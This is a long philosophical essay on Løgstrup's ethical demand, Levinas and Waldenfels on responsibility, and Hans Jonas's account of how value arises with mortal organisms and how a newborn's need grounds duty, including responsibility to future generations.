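- It is radical. I have to work out for myself what would be good for her, and do it for her sake, even when it upsets my own plans. Nor does she have a right to it that she could hold against me.
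- It is one-sided, so helping her gives me no claim to anything in return. Løgstrup bases this on the idea that we have received our lives as a gift, and are in no position to send anyone a bill.
- It is unfulfillable.

Løgstrup also makes restraint part of the demand. He says that being responsible for someone never means taking over the responsibility that is properly hers. This resembles Heidegger's warning about leaping in, but differs greatly from Levinas's substitution, in which I answer even for what the other person does.

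It may seem odd to speak of a demand if the other person has no right to my help. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall raises this objection in *Beyond the Ethical Demand (Book 1); and, Concern for the Other*, a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He grants that Løgstrup has described a basic responsibility to care for one another, but asks what it has to do with demands, since on Løgstrup's view our dependence gives nobody the authority to make one. Martin responds with an example from the film *All Is Lost*, in which a sailor is alone in the Indian Ocean with a hole in his boat. The sailor's situation demands that he patch the hull, though there is nobody within a thousand miles to order him to.

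### A demand that no one can meet

The same example helps explain how a demand can hold even when it cannot be fulfilled. Alasdair MacIntyre, who otherwise admired Løgstrup, objected that it makes no sense to tell someone "This cannot be done; do it". Martin replies that this objection applies to giving orders, which Løgstrup is not talking about. The sailor's situation requires him to patch the hull whether or not he can.

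Løgstrup still has to explain why nobody can do what the demand requires. One of his reasons is that human beings always act partly from selfish motives, as Luther and Freud also believed. Martin tests this with a commuter who sees a toddler run onto a moving escalator, too far from his mother for her to catch him. The commuter sprints up the stairs and reaches him just in time. She might have been hoping for gratitude, but Løgstrup gives no reason to think she must have been, and his claim fails if even one person ever acts without a selfish motive.

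His other reason does not depend on human nature. Løgstrup writes that the demand asks that it should not have been necessary. Martin compares a mother who tells her son that he ought to thank his grandfather without being told. Up to that moment the boy could have done so, and now he can't. Martin writes "the situation demands that ..." as DE(...), and "the commuter rescues the child" as *q*. The ethical demand then has the form

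DE(*q* & ~DE(*q*)).

In words, the situation demands that she rescue the child and that it not demand this of her. This is not a contradiction, but it implies both DE(*q*) and DE(~DE(*q*)). If the demand exists, part of what it requires, namely that there be no such demand, is already false.

Martin doubts that our experience has this structure. The best evidence for it is that we think less of a Samaritan who helps only after fighting off the urge to walk past, and who resents the wounded man throughout. Perhaps the situation calls for spontaneous help, which nobody can give in answer to a demand. But if being spontaneous only means having no contrary wish to overcome, some people sometimes manage it, and Løgstrup's demand would be hard to meet but not impossible. He would lose little by admitting this, because the commuter's duty to the child doesn't depend on whether she can fulfill it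 perfectly.

### Must the one who helps be vulnerable?

Løgstrup's account requires one person to have the power to help or spoil another's life. In his examples, the person with this power usually depends on others too, since the stranger who gives me directions may have to trust somebody else tomorrow. But she is under the demand because of the power she has now. The woman who finds the infant in the hut would be under it too, even if nothing could hurt her. Løgstrup says the demand is one-sided because our lives are gifts, so a god that owed its existence to nobody might fit his account less well. Such a god could perhaps ask for something in return, but it would still have the infant's life in its hands.

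Levinas gives different answers in two books. In *Totality and Infinity*, a woman with milk and a blanket is rich compared with an infant, and the infant's poverty is enough to obligate her. In *Otherwise than Being*, he insists that only a being who eats can be there for another, because giving means taking the bread out of one's own mouth, so someone who never went hungry could hand out bread without giving in this sense.

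Levinas uses "vulnerability" to mean both openness to harm and being affected by others whether we like it or not. Perpich says that a self which others could not affect would have to be a stone. A woman who cannot be harmed is still vulnerable in the second sense if she can't bear to hear the infant cry. Cold cannot hurt her, but she suffers for a child whom it can hurt. If Levinas insists that she must also be able to go hungry, that may limit what her giving can mean, but it doesn't show that the infant has any less of a claim on her.

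### Someone who feels nothing

Levinas and Løgstrup were phenomenologists, philosophers who try to describe experience as we live it. Martin warns that we distort Løgstrup if we read him as offering proofs. Perpich sees a similar difficulty with Levinas, whose readers can either build an argument he would have distrusted or repeat his formulas until they sound obvious. But a description convinces only people who recognise what it describes, so it would not convince someone who looked at the infant in the hut and felt nothing.

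Levinas often discussed Cain, who has killed his brother and asks God, "Am I my brother's keeper?" Perpich thinks Cain can't be sincere, because anyone who asks whether he owes something to others already lives in a world where people owe things to one another. The moon owes nothing to the earth and could never wonder whether it did. Mèlich reports a different reading, on which Levinas took Cain's answer to be sincere but lacking in ethics. Cain is right that he and Abel are separate beings, but he sees nothing more between them.

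Mèlich's Cain is the harder case. Perpich shows that Cain knows what an obligation is, but he can still deny that obligations exist, just as a person can know what a witch is and deny that there are any. She does not claim to have refuted him. On her reading, Levinas describes what makes it possible for people to owe one another anything, and leaves open what they owe. This position is modest and defensible, though it gives Cain no reason to change his mind.

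A better reply is that Cain's reason to help doesn't depend on his feelings. If that reason comes from the infant's need, a man who feels nothing has the same reason as everyone else, just as a colour-blind driver has to stop at a red light and can learn to do so by watching other people. This fits Løgstrup's view that the ethical demand comes from the situation, not from anyone's feelings about it.

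But Martin says that if the sailor had wanted his boat to sink, as a protest against pollution, the situation would not demand that he patch it. What the situation demands of the sailor therefore depends on what he wants. If the same were true of the Samaritan, a traveller who cared nothing for the wounded man would face no demand. Løgstrup's defenders have to say that in this case the traveller owes help because of what the wounded man stands to lose, whatever the traveller wants. That seems right, but it is a moral claim, and no description of how the encounter feels can prove it to someone who doubts it. Jonas thought that a newborn could convince even the doubter, and ran into the same difficulty.

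### When there is a third person

Suppose the woman finds two infants in the hut and has enough milk for one. On Levinas's account, she seems to owe everything to each of them.

Levinas thought that if there were only two people in the world, my responsibility would have no limit. But there is always a third party, and Carbone stresses that this party is present from the start, because meeting one person already involves me with all the others. I then have to compare people whom Levinas considers beyond comparison, and ask who has done what to whom and whose need is greater. He thinks justice begins here, and with it theory, law and the state. The third party also limits what I owe to any one person. I become an equal among equals, so others have duties to me as well. And if my neighbour attacks someone, I may have to stop him for the victim's sake, however much I owe him.

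None of this tells the woman which infant to feed. Perpich accepts that Levinas offers no rule. She thinks he can't tell us whether to fib about a friend's haircut, or even why we should keep our promises, and that he has most to say about policies that deny people's humanity, such as racist ones. But a town council that is no longer racist still has to decide how many families it can house. Levinas would reply that he meant the face to remind the council that its responsibility doesn't end with a fair decision, not to replace the council. Even if a hospital runs its waiting list for kidneys fairly, someone will still die waiting, and her family deserve more than to hear that the list was fair.

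Løgstrup leaves more to ordinary social norms. He thinks the silent demand reaches us through particular relationships, such as those between husband and wife or teacher and pupil. A teacher with thirty pupils cannot give all of them her whole evening, but she can get some idea of how to divide it from the customs of her profession. Unlike the demand, these norms allow people to make claims on one another and expect something in return. They can also be unjust, in which case the demand gives the teacher a reason to go beyond them.

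The German phenomenologist Bernhard Waldenfels changes Levinas's account at an earlier point. In his "responsive ethics" the other person's claim still comes first, and I cannot avoid answering it, since looking away is also an answer. But I have to invent my answer, which gives me more freedom than Levinas allows the self, which he calls a hostage. According to Breuer, Waldenfels wants to explain how a claim that begins with the other can become mutual trust. This trust can't rest on evidence that the other is reliable, or I would trust only people who resemble my friends. I have to trust first, and my trust may then create a new community.

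Waldenfels has applied this idea to refugees, whom he calls "guests on call" because they wait without knowing whether they may stay. He argues for an unconditional hospitality that people can practise only under particular conditions. The refugee's claim holds regardless of her papers or usefulness, though how a town answers it depends on how many beds and teachers it has.

Waldenfels's revision is more practical than anything in *Otherwise than Being*, and it includes the trust with which Løgstrup began. It would fail if it made mutual trust a condition of the other person's claim on me, because someone in a coma will never return that trust. Waldenfels avoids this by having me give trust before I receive any. This explains how care can grow into a shared life, but the duty to a person who will never respond still rests on her vulnerability alone, as it did for Levinas.

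### Can an animal have a face?

In an interview published in 1988 as "The Paradox of Morality", Levinas said that we can't entirely deny that a dog has a face, but that we find the face first in human beings and understand the dog's face through theirs. He said he didn't know whether a snake has one. He agreed that we should not make animals suffer needlessly.

Levinas had reason to think well of dogs. In a short 1975 essay, he remembered a stray that he and his fellow prisoners of war called Bobby. The local people looked at the prisoners as if they were less than human, but Bobby greeted them daily with delighted barking. Levinas called him the last Kantian in Nazi Germany, though he added that Bobby lacked the brain to universalise his maxims.

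Levinas's hesitation about animals is hard to square with his account of the face. If the face is not a set of features, we can't examine a snake to find out whether it has one. He seems to have been swayed by the thought that living things struggle to stay alive and only human beings can put someone else's life before their own. That may be a good reason to doubt that a snake can have responsibilities, but it doesn't show that we can't be responsible for the snake. A newborn can't put others first either, and Levinas would not have denied that it has a face.

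Løgstrup wrote about relations between people, but his account extends to animals more easily than Levinas's does. A dog trusts its owner, who has most of its life in his hands. A snake in a tank probably trusts nobody, yet it will die if its keeper forgets to turn on the heat lamp. If the keeper owes the snake anything, dependence must be enough to create an obligation without trust. A houseplant also depends on its owner, but neither Levinas nor Løgstrup explains whether she has any reason to water it for its own sake.

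## Why did Hans Jonas think that value begins with beings that can die?

In Jonas's view, a houseplant has something at stake when its owner forgets to water it. It could die, and most of what its roots and leaves do helps to prevent that. A stone on the same windowsill has nothing to lose. Jonas held that value came into the world with the first beings that, like the plant, had to keep themselves in existence and could fail to do so.

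Jonas worked on this idea for nearly fifty years. During the Second World War he fought in the British army's Jewish Brigade, and *Hans Jonas’ Philosophy of the Organism* quotes a letter from the front in which he told his wife that freedom was the "guiding concept" for interpreting life. He then wrote a book, but a couple of American publishers rejected it, so he reworked parts of it as essays and collected them in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). In 1991, two years before he died, he set out the argument again in an Amsterdam lecture, "The Burden and Blessing of Mortality", which was published in 1992 and in Portuguese as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade* (2009).

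### From metabolism to value

The argument has six steps:

1. A stone goes on existing simply by remaining what it is.
2. An organism goes on existing only by exchanging matter with its surroundings.
3. It therefore depends on things it may fail to get.
4. It therefore has needs.
5. Its existence is therefore something it has to keep affirming against the possibility of not existing.
6. With this affirmation, value enters the world.

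Jonas knew that a hard enough blow can shatter a diamond, but the diamond doesn't have to do anything to last until then. If the same particles are in the same arrangement a century from now, it is still the same diamond.

This test fails for living things. If a biologist examined a cat twice, several years apart, and found exactly the same particles, she would conclude that the cat had died soon after the first examination. A living cat keeps its form while metabolism replaces its matter. It is independent of any particular matter, but only because it constantly takes in new matter. Jonas called this "needful freedom". The freedom does not involve choice, since the cat cannot stop replacing its atoms. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo likewise describes life's relation to matter as one of both need and freedom.

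A car needs petrol only if somebody wants to drive it, and it is still a car when the tank is empty. But a cat that gets no food soon dies and stops being a cat. Jonas says that an organism's being is its own doing, meaning that it has to keep acting for as long as it exists.

The step from need to value is the boldest. Jonas reasons that a being clings only to what it can lose. An organism affirms its own life by keeping itself going, and it can do so only because there is an alternative to reject. He then asks whether value could enter an otherwise indifferent universe only through mortality, though he admits that this is speculation. He also conjectures that being as a whole affirms itself through organisms, but a reader can accept the six steps without accepting that.

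### A stone, a flame and a bacterium

A candle flame is an awkward case for Jonas because, like a living thing, it keeps its shape while matter flows through it. It takes in wax vapour and oxygen, gives off carbon dioxide and water vapour, and goes out if wax or oxygen runs short. If exchanging matter and depending on a supply were enough for value, lighting a candle would create value.

Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter*, reply that nothing so far suggests that a flame can regulate its interactions with its surroundings. The bacterium *E. coli* can do this. It tumbles at random, but less often when the sugar concentration is rising, so on the whole it swims towards the sugar. If it runs out of glucose, it starts making the enzymes it needs to digest lactose, whereas a flame that is running out of wax just gets smaller.

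Jonas's six steps do not include regulation. Hverven and Netland credit the idea to Di Paolo, who argued in 2005 that Jonas's account was incomplete without it. If a system merely maintains itself until it breaks down, nothing it does distinguishes a good situation from a bad one. A system that regulates itself can respond to a worsening situation before it breaks down, an ability Di Paolo calls adaptivity. Adaptivity separates the bacterium from the flame, which Jonas's steps alone do not.

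### The place of feeling

In the 1991 lecture, Jonas says that something can be worthwhile only for a being that feels it, so the capacity to feel is the source of all other values. He thinks we cannot know where this capacity began. He suspects that the first cells had a very faint trace of it, and is confident that it existed by the time there were animals that could perceive and move.

This is a problem for his argument. If a bacterium feels nothing, it still has needs, but on Jonas's own account nothing is worthwhile for it. Value would then have begun with some later animal, and there might be none for the houseplant. Unless his suspicion about the first cells is correct, the six steps don't establish value in the simplest organisms.

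Feeling also changes what an organism is trying to preserve. A hawk's eyesight helps it survive, but seeing also becomes part of the life the hawk is trying to preserve. Jonas points out that even very sick people who want to live want to go on thinking and feeling, not just digesting.

Any being that can feel pleasure can also feel pain. Jonas thinks the pessimists are probably right that there has been more suffering than joy in the world, but he denies that the world would have been better without feeling. He gives double weight to the votes of the unfortunate and observes that even people in great misery seldom kill themselves. But they may go on living because they are afraid of dying or because their children need them, and animals such as caged hens cannot vote at all. Jonas also argues, without relying on votes, that the presence of anything worthwhile outweighs any amount of suffering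 that comes with it. This would make a universe with one happy afternoon and endless torture better than an empty one, which few people would accept.

### Being able to die and having to die

For Jonas, "mortal" means both that a being can die at any moment, which he calls the burden of mortality, and that it must die eventually, which he calls the blessing. His argument about value uses only the burden. He notes that some species of sea anemone, bivalve mollusc and bony fish do not age. An anemone that never aged would still have to feed, and a sea slug could still eat it.

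The blessing is what death makes possible for others. Natural selection works through death, so death played a part in producing creatures that can feel. When he turns to human history, Jonas relies on what his friend Hannah Arendt called natality, the fact that each of us is born into a world where others have long been living. The young see things for the first time and ask questions that their elders stopped asking. But the earth can support only so many people, so the old have to die to make room for the young. For this reason Jonas opposed using medicine to extend life beyond its natural span. He also thought that civilisation had a duty to fight early death from hunger, disease and war, and that having to die is a blessing only after a full life.

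Jonas also argues that someone who accepts all this would not benefit from being made an exception. He cites the Struldbruggs in Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, who live forever and are miserable. Since Swift also makes them senile, Jonas supposes instead that medicine keeps the body healthy. The brain could still hold only so much, so the person would eventually either lose her past, and with it her identity, or live in the past and have no real present. Jonas gives himself as an example. At 87 he could still be moved by the paintings and poems he had grown old with, but he did not understand contemporary art, and he found it reassuring that he would not go on becoming more of a stranger in the world.

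The argument about memory is not very strong, because people already forget most of their childhood without becoming someone else. The argument about making room is better, but it depends on the world being crowded and old people being set in their ways. *The Burden that Makes us Feel* (2026) calls the burden biological and the blessing existential, which fits the different ways they work. An ageless population with very few children might grow dull, but its members would still have needs, so value in Jonas's sense would still exist.

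### The torpedo

In the 1940s, Norbert Wiener and other founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, claimed that some machines are purposeful in themselves. A clock serves a purpose but isn't heading for any final state, whereas a target-seeking torpedo is heading for a ship. It picks up the sound of the ship's propellers, and when it drifts off course, the change in the signal makes it steer back, which engineers call feedback. A cat chasing a mouse also corrects its course, and the cyberneticians thought the cat and the torpedo were purposeful for the same reason.

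Jonas attacked this view in a 1953 essay that he reprinted in *The Phenomenon of Life*. He argued that the cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the crew who fire it but has none of its own. Feedback explains how it reaches the ship, but not why reaching the ship should count as success for the torpedo. If its makers had wired it to avoid ships, it would have been no better or worse off.

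Jonas gave two reasons why a cat differs from a torpedo. First, a torpedo exists whether it is running or lying in a storeroom, while a cat has to stay active to exist. Second, the cyberneticians' model includes only perception and movement. An animal also has emotion, which connects the two, as when a cat looks for a mouse because it is hungry.

If engineers added a fuel gauge and a program that steered the torpedo to a supply ship whenever it ran low, it would regulate its own supply, rather as a bacterium does. Jonas could still reply that a torpedo without fuel sinks to the seabed but remains a torpedo. *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) explains that Jonas based the reality of purpose on phenomenology and not on scientific explanation. This makes his criticism hard to answer by building a better machine, but it also leaves engineers without a test that any machine could pass.

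### Does keeping oneself going amount to valuing?

The French philosopher Renaud Barbaras objects that we observe metabolism only from outside, and that nothing in the process justifies attributing an inner life to the organism. He thinks Jonas knows concern from his own experience and projects it onto bacteria.

Jonas knew about the difficulty. He imagines a god who is a perfect mathematician and sees the world only as matter in motion. This god could calculate the path of every particle in a cat, but he would miss that the cat is a single being with a life of its own. Human beings notice this because they are living bodies themselves, and Jonas concludes that "life can be known only by life". This seems to support Barbaras, since it suggests that we understand the cat by looking into ourselves first.

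Hverven and Netland defend Jonas with passages from his less familiar writings. In a 1969 essay, he argued that we get to know our own minds only through dealing with other people, so we could not have begun with ourselves and projected outwards. He added that animals can recognise greed or aggression in other animals, even of a different species. In the book that the publishers rejected, he described tickling a lizard with a stalk of grass to find out whether it was alive, and watching a sapling for several days to see whether it grew. On this view, people encounter living things as living before they have any theory about particles. Hverven and Netland admit that Jonas is not consistent, since a few pages after he introduces the lizard, he writes that we see it move but know about excitement only from within.

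Even if Hverven and Netland are right about how we recognise life, Jonas also needs to show that things matter to living beings. A gardener can see that a sapling is alive and still doubt that anything matters to it. First impressions can also mislead us. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and nearly all described the shapes as characters who chased, fought or hid. Hverven and Netland accept that we make such mistakes and think that a closer look usually corrects them. It would certainly correct a mistake about the triangles, but two people can agree about every detail of a sapling's growth and still disagree about whether it is concerned for itself.

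Hverven and Netland add their own objection that Jonas seems to credit organisms with purpose and inner life to the degree that they resemble human beings. This could lead us to underrate an octopus, which has most of its nerve cells in its arms and may experience things in ways we would not recognise.

Jonas could more easily defend a weaker claim, that one kind of value begins with living things. Water is good for a houseplant and salt is bad for it, even if the plant feels nothing. Oil is good for a car only because someone wants the car to run, but water would be good for the plant even if nobody wanted the plant to live. Nothing is good or bad for a stone in this way. Jonas's argument supports this weaker claim fairly well. But he also claims that living things affirm their own lives, and a plant can benefit from water without affirming its life or finding it worthwhile.

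### Can natural selection explain striving without purpose?

Bacteria act as if they wanted to live, and biologists can explain this without supposing that bacteria want anything. Bacteria that swam towards food left more descendants than bacteria that swam away from it, so most of today's bacteria swim towards it.

Jonas accepted evolution, but he thought that scientists left purposes out of their explanations as a rule of method, not because they had discovered that there were none. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward call his approach "antiscientific". Hverven and Netland reply that he rejects only the idea that natural science tells the whole truth about nature. They seem right, but this does little to support Jonas's view that nature contains purposes. If a method cannot detect purposes, its failure to find any is not evidence for or against them.

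Jonas points to the critics of purpose as positive evidence for it. Anyone who argues that there are no purposes is trying to convince somebody, and that is a purpose. He retells the story of Ernst Brücke and Emil du Bois-Reymond, two young physiologists who pledged in the 1840s to establish that only physical and chemical forces are at work in an organism. In making the pledge, they relied on a promise to guide their actions.

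This is persuasive about human beings, and Jonas uses Darwin to extend it to the rest of life. If human beings descended from simpler organisms by small steps, it would be strange if purpose had appeared all at once with us. Hverven and Netland think this puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats human beings as the exception. The argument is good for cats and probably for lizards, but it is weaker for bacteria, because gradual descent doesn't mean that every trait goes back to the beginning. Sight, for example, evolved in the descendants of organisms that couldn't see at all.

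Jonas also argues that natural selection cannot explain consciousness if only physical events cause behaviour. An unconscious robot that behaved in the same way would have survived just as well, so consciousness would be useless. Jonas finds this absurd and trusts our experience that feelings affect what we do. A materialist can agree that pain makes us pull a hand away from a stove, because pain is a brain process and therefore one of the physical causes. Jonas's argument works only against materialists who think that feelings are something more than brain processes.

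Natural selection and purpose can both be real. People get hungry because ancestors who didn't were more likely to starve, but that doesn't make hunger matter less to people today. Similarly, selection explains how bacteria came to swim towards sugar, but it doesn't settle whether the sugar matters to them.

### Does value need metabolism, or death?

Jonas says that a machine can stop and still exist, while an organism has to keep going, but some organisms can stop and survive. A tardigrade, a tiny animal that lives in moss, can dry out, shut down nearly all its chemistry and revive years later when it gets wet. Human embryos have developed into healthy children after about thirty years in liquid nitrogen. A defender of Jonas can say that a frozen embryo's existence is still precarious, because it will die if it thaws improperly. But the embryo does nothing to prevent this and depends on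 the clinic's staff to keep topping up the nitrogen.

Imagine a creature made of crystal that keeps the same atoms all its life. It has to find sunlight every day to repair its cracks, and if it runs out of energy, it falls apart. It lacks needful freedom, because it takes in energy but no new matter. Yet it has to act to go on existing, and it can fail. It would look for sunlight much as a bacterium looks for sugar. If the bacterium's need brings value into the world, it is hard to see why the creature's need would not. Hverven and Netland allow that other things can be finite and vulnerable, but they think organisms stand out because their vulnerability matters to them. Judging by the crystal creature, whether vulnerability matters to a being seems to depend on precariousness together with Di Paolo's adaptivity, and metabolism is just the only way of life we know of that has both. Some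 writers hope to build artificial agents that would have both without being alive.

Jonas also assumes that the failure has to be fatal. For a bacterium this is nearly true, since not much can go wrong for it except damage and death. A cat can also be in pain, go hungry or lose its kittens. Even Prometheus, who cannot die, would be better off if the eagle stopped eating his liver. By Jonas's own account of feeling, being able to fare better or worse in this way should be enough for value.

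Jonas could answer that a being like Prometheus could never have come about, because feeling arose only in creatures that had to keep themselves alive. This may be true of life on earth, but it would make the risk of death part of the cause of feeling, and so of how value came into the world, rather than the ground of that value. Jonas's image of the gate fits this reading, since visitors who have entered through a gate do not need it to stay. He needs only the weaker claim that nothing can have value for a being unless things can go better or worse for it.

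Even if a cholera bacterium values its own life, that alone gives a doctor no reason to spare it. Jonas used the example of a newborn child to explain how one being's need can become another's duty.

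## How does Jonas get from a newborn's need to a duty?

Jonas gave his answer in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984). He feared that modern technology could ruin the earth for later generations, and the German environmental movement soon took up the book. He based the book's ethics on his earlier claim that organisms have purposes of their own. Because that claim covers bacteria as well as infants, he had to explain why it is terrible for a doctor to let a newborn starve but not wrong to kill cholera bacteria.

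### From purposes to claims

Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, follows Jonas's argument from purposes to values, then to the good, and finally to duty. Once we know that hammers are for driving nails, we can call one with a loose head bad, whether or not we care about hammers. The hammer's purpose belongs to the people who make and use it. A court also gets its purpose from people, but it works only if its judges care about justice. A cat stalking a mouse has a purpose that nobody gave it. Jonas concludes that nature contains values, since it is good for an organism to achieve its purposes and bad for it to fail.

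So far, catching the mouse is good only for the cat. Jonas then claims that being able to have purposes is good in itself. He treats it as an axiom that a world with purposes is infinitely better than a world without any. He admits in a footnote that this is something of an *ad hominem* argument, because it exploits a preference his readers already have. Theis finds the reasoning blurred here, and it does seem to be the weakest step. I can be glad to have purposes and still doubt that a lifeless planet is worse than a living one, since a lifeless planet has nobody on it to miss anything.

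Jonas says that whatever is good in itself ought to exist, but this alone doesn't oblige anyone to act. In a 1992 book of essays, which *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) quotes, he gives two conditions for a being's claim to fall on a particular person. The being must be vulnerable, and it must be within that person's power, whether by accident or, more bindingly, by her own choice. It need not be useful to her or able to talk to her. The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* describes this as the point where what ought to be becomes what someone ought to do.

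But the cholera bacterium meets both conditions, since it can die and the doctor has the antibiotics. Jonas accepts that living things have to use other living things, and he says that nature must give way to human beings and their higher dignity. Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, argues that anyone who extends claims so widely has to rank them. The two conditions do not provide a ranking, so the newborn's claim must rest on more than its being alive, vulnerable and in someone's power. The obvious candidates are that it can suffer and that it has a human life ahead of it.

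### "Look and you know"

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked how anyone could get from statements about what is the case to a conclusion about what ought to be. Many philosophers have since held that it can't be done. Jonas thought one counterexample would refute them, and he offered the newborn. As Chernilo quotes him, its "mere breathing uncontradictably addresses an ought to the world around", namely to take care of it. Jonas added that one only has to look at the newborn to know this.

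A newborn is a good example because little besides its need could explain the duty. It has agreed to nothing, it can offer nothing in return, and nobody asks whether it deserves to be fed. Jonas thinks parents have an additional reason to look after it, because in conceiving a child they implicitly promised not to let it fall back into nothing. But the woman who finds the infant in the hut also owes it care because she is there, even though she has promised nothing.

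Jonas knew that people can ignore a newborn's claim. Some societies have required parents to abandon infants or sacrifice their firstborn. He replied that the child's need makes the claim valid even when nobody heeds it, while a feeling of responsibility gets people to act on it. Most parents have this feeling without any instruction, and Jonas calls their care the only fully selfless behaviour that nature supplies. Farrell (2010), in *Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, points out that Jonas made parenthood the model for political responsibility but left sexual reproduction out of his account of human nature. The omission matters because the organism in Jonas's biology works to keep itself going, whereas a parent caring for a child works for somebody else.

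Does the newborn prove that there is a duty, or only arouse a feeling? *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people may not feel responsible when they see a newborn, and that even one such person would deprive Jonas's view of universal validity. But one person's failure to feel responsible wouldn't show that there is no duty, just as a theorem is still true if one person can't follow its proof. Jonas, however, has no proof to point to, so he can only ask the doubter to look again.

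Another worry is that people would have this feeling whether or not there was a duty. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz suggested in 1943 that round cheeks, big eyes and a high forehead trigger care in adults, which would explain why people also coo over puppies. Suppose a babysitter hears crying from a cot, hurries over and finds a doll with a loudspeaker in it. She felt the same pull a baby would have caused, but she stops worrying because a doll can't be hungry. She treats the feeling as a fallible sign of need. This supports Jonas's view that the duty comes from the child and not from our emotions. But it doesn't take him from "is" to "ought", because the babysitter already believes that a helpless child's hunger is a reason to feed it.

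Jonas had another answer to Hume. He argued that the gap between "is" and "ought" exists only if nature contains no values, and that this picture of nature is a metaphysical assumption that modern philosophers adopted along with modern science. But the gap reappears even if he is right about nature. A passer-by can accept as a fact that starvation is bad for the newborn and still ask why he should do anything about it. The best reply is that he can easily prevent it, but this relies on a moral premise that Jonas has not derived from biology. In his example, that premise is about as hard to deny as any in ethics, and other moral theories also have to start from premises they cannot prove.

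### Why the powerful owe more

Moser argues that Jonas reversed an old idea of responsibility. For centuries, the weak had to answer to the strong, as subjects did to a king and everyone did to God. She quotes an Austrian constitutional law of 1867 that declared the emperor sacred, *unverletzlich* and not responsible to anyone. *Unverletzlich* means "inviolable" in a legal text, but it is also the ordinary German word for "invulnerable". Jonas says instead that people with power have to answer to whoever is at their mercy, and that they owe more the more power they have.

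Jonas reverses Kant's saying that you can because you ought, which means that morality never requires the impossible. He says that you ought because you can, and because you are already using your power. If a nurse has the only key to the medicine cupboard, it is up to her to fetch the insulin. If she drops the key and a visitor picks it up, the visitor becomes responsible, though nothing else about him has changed.

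Responsibility in this sense isn't reciprocal, as a contract is, because the newborn owes its rescuer nothing. Jonas does say that anyone responsible for others is also somebody's responsibility, since we all live among other people. This is true of human lives, but it isn't what makes the duty binding. A mother who had come into the world fully grown and needing no one would owe her baby as much as any other mother does. Jonas's argument therefore rests on the patient's vulnerability, not the agent's. On his view, the woman in the hut would owe the infant even more if invulnerability gave her more power to help.

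The agent must be able to recognise a claim and act on it, even against her own interests. Jonas thought that only human beings can do this. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that he never explained why other animals can't, though he could drop this view without weakening the newborn's claim on us.

### Parent and statesman

Jonas had two models of responsibility, the parent and the statesman. Parents become responsible by nature and can't resign. They know the child and do most of the caring themselves. A statesman seeks office, can lose it, and works through institutions for people he has mostly never met. Jonas thought a statesman should want power over people only to use it for their benefit.

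Jonas thinks the parent and the statesman have a good deal in common. Each is responsible for the whole of someone's welfare, from bare survival to a good life. Neither can take a break, because the needs of the child and the country continue. Both also have to think about the future, but the parent's task ends when the child grows up, while a society is never complete. Jonas rejected Marx's belief that history was leading to a final state of freedom. He therefore gives the statesman a modest rule, which is to do nothing that would prevent others like him from coming after him. Theis finds much of this too general to be useful, and wonders what it would mean to look after the identity of a large and complex society.

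The comparison can also be criticized as paternalistic. Parents may decide for a baby because it can't decide for itself, but citizens can decide for themselves. Jonas doubted that democracies would make sacrifices for the distant future. According to Chernilo, Jonas was prepared to accept rule by well-meaning experts as a lesser evil, and was wrongly impressed by the efficiency of central planning in socialist countries.

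Jonas's own writings contain a good reply to this. In his lecture *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he asked whether schools should give children drugs to make them willing to learn, and he worried that such methods turn responsible people into programmed ones. He distinguished care that preempts from care that enables, much as Heidegger distinguished leaping in from leaping ahead. He also thought that parents should bring up children who can take responsibility. A government of experts that stopped citizens from making decisions would weaken the ability it was supposed to preserve. Chernilo similarly says that Jonas should have been less harsh on democracy if he valued self-government so highly.

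This defends the theory better than it defends Jonas's politics. But he had noticed a real problem. As he put it in the lecture, "the non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless". People who will be born in 2150 can't protect their interests by voting now. A parliament could appoint somebody to speak for them without handing over the government to experts. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016.

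### When nature became vulnerable

Jonas began the lecture with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*. It praises human beings for crossing the sea, netting fish and ploughing the earth year after year, but also calls the earth deathless and unwearied. The Greeks thought nature would recover from whatever people took, so people needed to be responsible only for what they did within the city, where they could wrong each other.

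Modern technology changed this, and people found out only after they had done damage. Its effects spread over the whole planet, add up over time, and are often irreversible. Nature and future people now meet the same two conditions as the newborn, since they are vulnerable and within our power. A newborn will die if we leave it alone, but our responsibility to nature and future people is largely a matter of restraint. A rainforest mostly needs us not to disturb it, and people born in two hundred years need us not to poison their water.

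Jonas's imperative is to act so that the effects of what we do are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He modelled the wording on Kant, who told people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Kant's test is whether such a principle would contradict itself. Jonas objects that a person can, without contradiction, want a splendid life for people today and the end of humanity afterwards. His own imperative concerns the real consequences of what many people are already doing, such as producing exhaust fumes, rather than what would happen if everyone did the same thing. It applies mainly to governments, because no one person's drive to work will change the climate.

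Jonas considered whether nature might also have a claim on us for its own sake. Theis finds his answer ambiguous, because Jonas suggests that nature may have moral rights of its own, but later in the book puts human beings first and speaks of nature's dignity without mentioning its rights. Jonas thought that our duties to nature and to human beings largely coincide in practice, because people can't live well on a ruined planet.

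### Must there be people?

The imperative combines a duty to avoid wrecking the lives of future people with a duty to make sure that there will be any. The example of the newborn supports the first duty quite well. If a company buries leaking barrels that will poison a village well in two centuries, the villagers who drink from it will be vulnerable and the company already has power over them, so the first duty applies even though none of them can complain yet.

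The newborn example gives much less support to the duty to make sure that people exist. Suppose everyone alive today freely decided to have no children, and robots looked after the last old people. Nobody would ever be left needing care, as a newborn can be. Jonas conceded that what does not exist has no claim to exist. He also wrote that it might be impossible to justify a duty to future people without religion.

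He nevertheless offered a justification that doesn't appeal to religion. He said this duty is strictly owed to the "idea of Man" rather than to future individuals. Human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility, and Jonas thought the first requirement of responsibility is that it continue to exist in the world. He granted that a person may have the right to take her own life in some circumstances, but he denied that humanity ever has that right. He said the duty would hold even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness.

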